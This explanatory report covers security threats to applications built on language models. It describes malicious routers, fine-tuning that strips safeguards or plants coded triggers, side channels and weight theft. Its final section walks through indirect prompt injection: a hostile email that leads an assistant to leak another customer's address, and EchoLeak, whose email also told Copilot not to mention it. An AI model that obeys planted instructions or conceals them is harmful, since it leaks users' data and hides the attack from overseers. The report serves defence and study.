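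Kirk also recommends accepting a key only from known network addresses. This suits Pellow, whose requests all come from one server, and a key copied from a public repository wouldn't work from anywhere else. It wouldn't stop an intruder already on that server. A scoped key, which permits only certain actions, limits what such an intruder can do. The assistant's key should be able to send questions to one model, but not switch on others or turn off logs.

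### A gateway with everyone's keys

Companies that use several providers often put a gateway between their own software and the APIs. The gateway holds a key for each provider, chooses where to send a request and records the cost. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway and software library, gets about 15 to 20 million installations a week. In March 2026, attackers used it to steal credentials:

1. On 19 March, attackers compromised Trivy, a program that checks other software for security flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the later attacks back to this one.
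2. LiteLLM's automated build process used Trivy, and this exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python software.
3. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's normal release process.
4. The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys for other servers and the settings where programs often keep API keys. It sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

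LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI holds the upload and download records. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check for infection.

As on Hugging Face, the download count overstates the number of victims. But Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the attack. Claims that the thieves also took customers' datasets were unconfirmed.

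A gateway makes this kind of theft worse. If Pellow calls one provider directly, malware on its server finds one API key. If Pellow uses a gateway that holds keys for ten providers, malware on the gateway finds all ten, and every program that depends on the gateway has to wait while Pellow replaces them.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time requested the newest version automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because it specified an exact version of each package. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that ignores releases younger than a set age, such as three days. Like quarantine on a private mirror, a cooldown would have avoided both malicious versions, but it needs an exception for urgent fixes.

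OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a different LiteLLM flaw from later in the year. Any logged-in user of a gateway could redirect a request to a server of their choice, and the gateway would send its provider key with it. A company that had given its staff limited accounts so that they wouldn't hold the real keys could still have lost those keys. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw.

### Routers that read or alter traffic

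Some customers reach models through a third-party gateway, often called a router. They may want lower prices, one bill for many models, or access from a country that a provider doesn't serve. Encryption protects the connections from customer to router and from router to provider, but the router itself holds the whole conversation in readable form, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains. Its operator can copy a password from a prompt or change the model's answer before the customer receives it.

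*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into the commands that a model sent to a coding agent. With 17 routers, someone used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and with one, someone stole cryptocurrency from a planted wallet.

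A short trial may miss such behaviour. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that one router behaved honestly for the first 50 requests. Another attacked only agents that ran commands without asking, and only on projects in two programming languages. The 2% rate is therefore a minimum for the routers tested, and the sample is weak evidence about well-known commercial services.

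An honest router operator can also pass traffic to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected routers as decoys, and other operators added them to their chains. The decoys carried traffic from 440 coding sessions, 401 of which ran commands without asking the user. The traffic exposed 99 credentials. Users in those sessions could not see where their prompts were going.

The researchers also tested a filter on the customer's computer that rejects commands involving unapproved websites or software packages. It blocked every ordinary attack and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. Attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by hosting their code on an approved site. Providers could sign their answers so that customers could detect changes, though this wouldn't stop a router from copying secrets. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did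 so.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers inside protected hardware that keeps its contents hidden even from the operator and can prove which program it is running. Customers would have to check that proof, and operators who profit from reading the traffic have no reason to offer it.

### Paying for one model and getting another

A router can also save money by answering with a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs". These services sell unofficial access to well-known models without disclosing where the answers come from, and researchers had used them in 187 academic papers.

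The team audited three of the services and compared their answers with those from the official APIs. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the shadow APIs. Of 24 model listings, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model by its answers to selected prompts. Zhang and colleagues caution that fingerprinting gives only probabilistic evidence, and that an unreliable service can also cause a low score.

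Detection is harder when a provider replaces only some of the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can do this at random, or use the real model whenever it recognises a test. Detection is also harder because honest providers use different settings, which change the wording of every answer.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for these settings. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and measures how surprising each answer would be if that copy had written it. For each token, let s be the surprise (minus the logarithm of the token's probability), H the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and σ² the variance. The score for an answer is

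z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √Σσ²

An ordinary answer scores near zero. The test first adjusts for settings that make the whole batch more or less surprising, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many such answers suggest that another model wrote some of the batch.

With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in total, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Substitutes from another developer were the easiest to detect. The hardest to detect was an older release of a Qwen model that replaced the newer one on the developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the test never detected this substitution at the 10% rate, even with 400 requests.

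A provider may also serve the right model at lower numerical precision, which costs less to run. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether an auditor can detect this depends on the model and the prompts.

API-TAIL needs the genuine model's weights, so Pellow could use it to check a company that hosts an open-weight model but not a router that sells access to a closed one. For a closed model, Pellow could send the same questions to the router and the official API and compare the answers. Buying directly from the provider is simpler, though Pellow would still be trusting the provider to serve the model it advertises.

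### Fine-tuning services

Many providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Pellow could upload its tickets, and the provider would train a private copy of the model on them and serve it through the API. An outsider who wants to poison training data has to get it past somebody's checks, whereas a fine-tuning customer chooses every example.

The customer can therefore weaken the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, largely removed its safeguards. Fine-tuning on common harmless datasets also weakened them, though less. Pellow's tickets show staff helping with almost every request, so a model trained on them might refuse less often. Pellow should test how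 often the model refuses harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

A later paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), offers a partial explanation. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where a model begins to refuse or comply, so a small amount of further training can undo it.

Narrow training can also have wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training examples presented the flawed code as material for a security class. A filter that checks only the code would treat both datasets alike.

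#### Screening the data

Providers can scan uploaded examples for harmful content, which stops careless attackers and is cheap enough to do for every customer. But in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on a dataset in which every example looked harmless, and the resulting model complied with 99% of harmful requests written in a code it had learned. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed even if each training example and each later question is harmless by itself, so a provider that checks them one at a time will miss it.

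#### Testing the result

The provider can ask the fine-tuned model harmful questions before releasing it. That would reveal damage Pellow might cause by accident, but not a backdoor whose trigger the provider doesn't know.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent caught 56.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, it would catch five or six, miss the rest, and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs, few enough for a provider to review by hand.

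Providers could also try Khilar's weight-reading method, since they have plenty of clean fine-tunes for comparison. The tricks that defeated it required control of the training process, but customers of a hosted service usually control only the data and a few settings. A provider would first have to check that the method works on models far larger than those Khilar tested.

#### Changing the training

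Qi, Panda and colleagues also tested a form of fine-tuning that limits how far the first few tokens of an answer can move from the original model's behaviour, and found that it made safeguards last longer under attack. A provider can apply this limit to every job without deciding which customers are malicious, but it may hinder customers who have a good reason to change how answers begin.

#### Limiting who may fine-tune

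| Control | What it does best | What it misses | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening data | Stops openly harmful examples | Examples that are harmful only in combination | Rejected uploads, such as a security company's training material |
| Testing the result | Finds accidental damage and some hidden attacks | Behaviour that needs an unknown trigger | A delay before the model is available |
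| Limiting access | Makes repeated attempts slower and easier to trace | Approved customers who turn malicious; stolen accounts | Paperwork, and exclusion of small or new companies |

Limits on access make the most sense for a provider's strongest models, where weakened safeguards could do the most harm. The provider can also keep checking questions and answers after release, because the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers. These controls don't apply to Pellow's open-weight model, which anyone can download and fine-tune on their own machine.

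A provider that approves Pellow for fine-tuning also relies on Pellow to manage its keys securely. If the key in Pellow's chat software can start training jobs, anyone who steals it can submit them under Pellow's name. Pellow should use a separate key for fine-tuning and cancel it when the job is done.

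## What can be attacked in the servers that run a model?

An attacker without an account or a stolen key can still attack the machines that answer requests. Pellow depends on a server it rents, which runs the fine-tuned model, and on the API provider's data centres. A request goes through much the same steps in both places.

| Step | What happens | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Software checks the key and the rate limit | Without this check, anyone on the internet can use the server |
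| Queue and batching | The request waits for an accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic, usually a GPU), which processes several requests together | A software flaw can expose one customer's data to another |
| Stored computation | The server reuses work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning | A fast reply can reveal that someone else sent the same text |
| Accelerator | The chip applies the weights to the prompt and generates tokens | An intruder may copy the weights or the prompts |
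| Streamed reply | The server sends tokens as they appear | Packet sizes and timing can reveal the topic |

Stored computation and streaming create side channels, which leak information through by-products such as timing and size. An attacker can exploit a side channel without breaking into any system.

### Stored prompts

A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. Many providers store the intermediate results, which is called prompt caching. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the server processes only the rest, and the first token arrives sooner.

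If customers share a prompt cache, one customer can test a guess about what another sent by timing the API's replies. Suppose a law firm sends a long draft contract to an API, and a rival with an earlier draft sends that draft to the same API. A fast first token suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for shared caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no other customer would have sent. In one procedure, a "victim" account sent a prompt, then an "attacker" account sent another with the same first 95%. In the other, the attacker's prompt was entirely new. The researchers timed each procedure 250 times and reported caching only if chance would produce a timing difference that large between the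 two less than once in 100 million tests.

Researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, unrelated customers shared a cache. OpenAI did this only for a model that turns text into numbers for search, and kept each organisation's cache separate for its chat model. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

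The attack works best on long prompts that the attacker can already guess. Accuracy was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance for very short prompts. To recover an unknown prompt, an attacker would have to guess it one token at a time, and a single mistake would ruin every later guess. Each guess also enters the cache, so a repeated measurement may detect only the attacker's own earlier request. *CacheProbe* (2026), an audit of gateway services, describes this kind of reconstruction as feasible, but Gu and colleagues could not make it work in practice. They thought it might be easier if the prompt followed a known template with a gap for personal details.

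Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. This loses little speed, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. But it doesn't separate Pellow's customers, because they all reach the provider through Pellow's account. One customer could send a guess at another's message and time the assistant's reply to check it, but most chat messages are probably too short for this to work.

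### Streamed answers

Encryption hides an answer's text but not its length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. When a server sends the answer one token at a time, anyone watching the connection can see roughly how long each token is and when it arrives.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an observer could use these patterns to tell what a user asked about. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. The two Microsoft researchers chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and used a language model to write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces so that cached prompts wouldn't distort the timing.

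The researchers recorded the encrypted traffic and trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the topic from packet sizes and the time between packets. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing. Their score combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%.

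The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models in the paper's detailed results, although the figure in the paper's text is 17. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes alone were enough for most models.

Conversations about money laundering would be much rarer in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. They projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

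The test was too small to establish this. The paper's figures imply that each test included about 2,340 ordinary conversations. With one false alarm among them, an observer who finds 10% of the target conversations would get:

- false alarms per 10,000 ordinary conversations: 10,000 ÷ 2,340 ≈ 4.3
- target conversations found: 0.1
- share of alerts that are correct: 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 4.3) ≈ 2.3%

The paper reports exactly 2.3% for four models, so a single false alarm can turn a perfect result into a poor one. The researchers also urge caution about these projections. But someone who observes the same person for weeks could combine evidence from many conversations, and the classifiers improved with more training data.

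Providers can add random filler to each packet, send several tokens together or insert fake packets. These defences were unusually weak on GPT-4o mini, where each lowered the attack's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Sending at least five tokens together removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Fake packets don't slow the reply, but they typically double or triple the traffic.

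OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random filler, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. The researchers' main results all predate the fixes and come from models that providers have since replaced.

Pellow could also send each answer to the customer all at once. An observer would then see only its total length, but the customer would wait longer for the first word.

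### Flaws in serving software

Pellow uses an inference server to run its model. A large model may need several processes or machines that pass data to one another. In Meta's Llama framework, the receiving process used pickle to unpack this data. An outsider who could reach that connection could send a malicious pickle and run code, without persuading anyone to download a model.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces how this flaw spread as developers copied code between projects, sometimes line for line. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025), the flaw affected software from NVIDIA and Microsoft, as well as the popular inference servers vLLM and SGLang. Fixing the original code doesn't fix the copies, and a bill of materials may not help find them because copied code often has no package name of its own.

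Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that could let an attacker take over the server without logging in. The chain starts with a small information leak in the part of the server that runs Python models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* lists model theft among the possible consequences. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23319 Triton Inference Server vulnerability analysis and mitigation* gives 15 May 2025 as the date of the report to NVIDIA and lists all versions before 25.07 as affected.

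In 2026, researchers at the security company Cyera found a flaw in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on your own computer. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) explains that an attacker could send a GGUF file with false tensor positions and sizes, which would make Ollama read past the end of the file's data into other parts of its memory. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that an attacker could use three requests to obtain API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Ollama released a fix on 25 February, ten weeks before Cyera disclosed the flaw.

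That flaw also shows why sharing a server is risky for customers. An accelerator may hold prompts from many customers at once, with only software keeping them apart. Cloud companies often run each customer's programs in a separate container, but containers on one machine share an operating system. Infosecurity Magazine notes that researchers had found a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to NVIDIA's chips, two weeks before the Triton flaws. A customer with very sensitive data can rent a whole machine to keep other customers off it, but an outsider could still exploit a flaw in its inference server.

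### Servers open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and many people have done this without requiring a password. Estimates of how many vary widely. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* tracked exposed servers for 293 days, while Censys' *Ollama Drama* tried to exclude decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the blog insecurestack, repeated an earlier search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

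| Source | Ollama servers | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once in 293 days |
| SentinelLABS | About 23,000 | Servers seen repeatedly |
| Censys | About 10,600 | Exposed services after removing suspected decoys |
| insecurestack | Over 25,000 | Results of one search in April 2026 |
| ThaiCERT, citing Cyera | Over 300,000 | Estimate published in May 2026 |

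SentinelLABS saw 36% of its servers only once, so its largest figure overstates how many were open at any one time. The Shodan search found only 1,139 servers in September 2025, but some of the increase since then comes from better indexing. Even by the lowest count in the table, strangers may be able to use thousands of servers at the owners' expense.

About 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling, which lets a model trigger actions in other software. If such a server is connected to private files or an email account, a stranger may be able to reach them through the model. Pellow can avoid this by keeping Ollama's default setting and routing every outside request through a gateway that checks a password.

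### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a provider's weights gets the original model, not an imitation trained on its answers. The thief can then remove the model's safeguards and run it where the provider can't monitor it, and the provider can't revoke the copy as it could a stolen key.

RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting old software to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

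| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outbound data |
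| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Each level includes the controls from the levels below it. The cost rises steeply, partly because RAND calls for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build level 5 facilities for running trained models, though in 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. The facilities would use data links that physically carry information in only one direction. Limited connectivity and fixed software would make the facilities a poor fit for most customers, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response.

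Laboratories rarely say which security level they meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that nobody does so publicly and that some model weights are still on researchers' laptops. In May 2025, Anthropic announced new protections aimed at attackers not backed by a state. They include limits on outbound data and approval by two people for sensitive actions. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, the company's later policy also covers insiders and includes RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for the industry.

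On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. A company at level 3 could not reliably keep out a government's hackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the Financial Times report as placing both companies below level 3. The rating relies on unnamed sources, but it fits Anthropic's stated aim in 2025.

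### Limits on outbound data

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a typical answer takes up a few kilobytes. A provider can therefore make the weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. In a statement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic says such limits "can leverage model weight size to create a security advantage".

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At two assumed limits, copying it out would take:

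- at 1 gigabit per second: 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes
- at 1 megabit per second: 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

The lower limit gives security staff three months to notice the theft. A thief could cut this to about 23 days by first quantising the weights to store each number in 4 bits instead of 16, though this would make the model somewhat worse.

The lower limit also restricts how much text the service can send. At about 4.5 characters per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 28,000 tokens of plain text a second, before any encryption or network overhead. A provider that needs to send ten times as much has to raise the limit tenfold, and a thief could then copy the full file in about nine days. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits would work well without hindering legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

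*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for security level 5, requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave the protected area over the network, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the intruder. Each organisation sets the exact rate. To save capacity, a provider can remove a model's hidden reasoning before the answer leaves the protected area. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Guards and searches are still necessary because a network limit can't stop someone from walking out with a drive.

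### Hardware-protected computing

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights on a disk or a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. An intruder who controls the machine's operating system may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware protection. The weights and prompts arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. It encrypts the results before they leave that area.

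If Pellow rents such a machine, it needs proof that the protection is on. The chip provides an attestation, in this case a signed report on its own state. In simplified form, the check works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. Pellow sends the chip a random number, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
3. The chip computes hashes of the software it has loaded and signs them together with the number.
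4. Pellow checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
5. If everything matches, Pellow sends the key to its weights, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.

As with a signed model, passing the check doesn't mean the software is safe. A server running a vulnerable version of Triton would pass if Pellow expected that version.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the machine's main processor for some of their security. Commercial designs don't aim to stop physical attacks, and an intruder might also combine several permitted operations to leak data.

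Researchers have broken these protections several times. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted the keys that sign attestations by exploiting how Intel processors run instructions ahead of time. In 2024, BadRAM defeated AMD's protection by using about $10 of equipment to make memory modules misreport their size. Intel and AMD released updates against these attacks.

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to spy on the connection between a processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel systems and signing keys from software running in the protected area of AMD systems, and showed that the attack could also undermine NVIDIA's protected accelerators. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report at step 3, and Pellow would then send its secrets to an unprotected machine. The attacker needs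 physical access to a server to install the device, so Pellow would still have to trust the data centre's locks and staff.

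## How can documents and tools take control of an application built on a model?

Attackers can target Pellow's assistant through the text it reads, even if Pellow locks down its server. A stranger who puts the right instructions in that text may be able to direct the assistant without needing an account, a stolen key or a flaw in the serving software.

### One stream of text

Pellow's assistant acts through tools, which are ordinary software functions such as an order look-up. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. Pellow's software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Tool results therefore join the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved documents in what *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens.

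The chat template's markers don't change this, because they are tokens too. Developers also train models to put the operator's instructions first and to treat documents as information, but this is a tendency learned from examples. A language model has no component that checks whether an instruction came from someone entitled to give it, whereas an operating system stops a program without the right permission from deleting a file, however the program words its request.

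In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction, while in an indirect one, an attacker puts it in a web page, email, shared document or other content that the model will read when processing someone else's request. The user is the victim of an indirect injection, and the attacker doesn't need to interact with the application directly.

Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a group that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Attackers are already trying it on the open web. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

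### A hostile email at Pellow

Suppose Pellow connects its assistant to the support inbox. On the website, the assistant can read only the orders of the customer who has logged in. Nobody logs in to send an email, so Pellow lets the inbox version look up any order and send replies. An attack could then go like this:

1. A stranger emails a complaint about a late delivery. Lower down, the email describes, as if it were routine procedure, how to handle the complaint. The procedure includes looking up another customer's order and quoting the delivery address.
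2. A member of staff asks the assistant to deal with the morning's messages. Pellow's software joins the system prompt, this request and the email into one text.
3. The model continues the text with a request to look up the other customer's order.
4. Pellow's software carries out the look-up, because the assistant has permission to read any order.
5. The model writes a polite reply containing the address, and the software sends it to the stranger.

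The stranger could not have looked up that order directly, but did so through the assistant, which had permission. Pellow made this possible at the design stage by giving the assistant access to every order so that it could answer email.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a similar attack, called EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which had to get through five boundaries.

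| What happened | Boundary crossed | Why nothing stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that seemed to address a human reader | From the internet into the company's mailbox | Microsoft's injection detector did not recognise the instructions |
| The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material | From outside text into the same prompt as confidential data | Copilot did not keep external email apart from internal files |
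| Copilot's answer included a web address with confidential details inside it | From private data into the answer | A filter removed external links, but only if they were written in the usual way |
| The chat window treated the address as an image and tried to load it | From the answer to the network | The window loaded images automatically, without a click |
| A Microsoft Teams service fetched the address | From an approved Microsoft site to the attacker's server | The browser's list of approved sites included a service that would fetch any address |

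The attacker also told Copilot in the email not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Copilot had no tool for sending email, but the attacker used the chat window's image loading instead. Anyone who checked only Copilot's list of tools might have missed this risk.

Microsoft finished fixing the service in May 2025, before the researchers published their findings in June, and customers did not have to install anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while a separate US government database listed it as 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, in the sense that the attack worked on a product companies were using. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

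Among other changes, Microsoft removed some links and images from incoming mail. It also reportedly gave companies a way to keep Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Blocking those messages restores the second boundary, but Copilot then can't use a supplier's email to answer a question about the supplier.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent find private messages and leak details from them by including those details in a web address it visited. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network might not have detected the leak. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

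### Defences that judge the text

Developers have tried to make models ignore planted instructions by wording prompts more carefully, training the models on examples of attacks and adding detectors. Many of these defences did very well in their first tests. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations showed that most of those tests had been too easy.

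Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automatic attacks not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used software that adapts its attacks by writing a set of attack texts, scoring the results and using the most promising texts to write the next set. In one version, a language model rewrites the best texts, and in another, training rewards a model for writing successful ones. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

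| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector looks for hostile text | Above 90% |
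| PIGuard | A separate detector, trained differently | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request and checks whether the model still asks for the same tools | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many of the new attacks looked like routine office work. One presented the attacker's goal as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the model treats the attacker's step as part of fulfilling that request. The attack is also hard to detect because real emails often contain procedures, and a stricter detector would block more real emails.

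On a subset of the tests, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. A company that has tested its assistant only with automated attacks may therefore overestimate the assistant's security.

Unlike a stranger emailing Pellow, these attackers could try repeatedly and, against the detectors, see how suspicious each attempt had looked. The percentages also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

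### Results from late 2026

Models have improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports several injection tests of that model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the benchmark in the first row and built the attacker for the next three. The extra safeguards in the last column include probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

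| Test | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 to 15 | No; fixed attacks from public competitions | 0.1% after 1 attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not tested |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 per scenario | Trained on the test scenarios, against earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
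| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | Trained for longer on the same scenarios | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 per scenario | Yes, against the test scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 per scenario | No; written against an older Claude model | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | None of 110 |

In the third row, an attacker got through at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, even with the probes on. Anthropic calls that test highly permissive, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with every failure. The result therefore probably overstates what most attackers could do. The first row, where the problem looks nearly solved, probably understates what a determined attacker could do.

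Another safety feature contributed to many of the successful attacks. When a filter flags a request as possibly involving dangerous hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead of Fable 5.1. Before Anthropic turned on the probes, all the stronger coding attacker's successful attacks came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, since the filter may have sent the more dangerous requests to the older model.

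On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had a success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. The rate for most others was between 24% and 53%. The comparison leaves out models that participants in the competition had attacked directly, because the attacks would work best on those models. Anthropic has since released a successor, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card.

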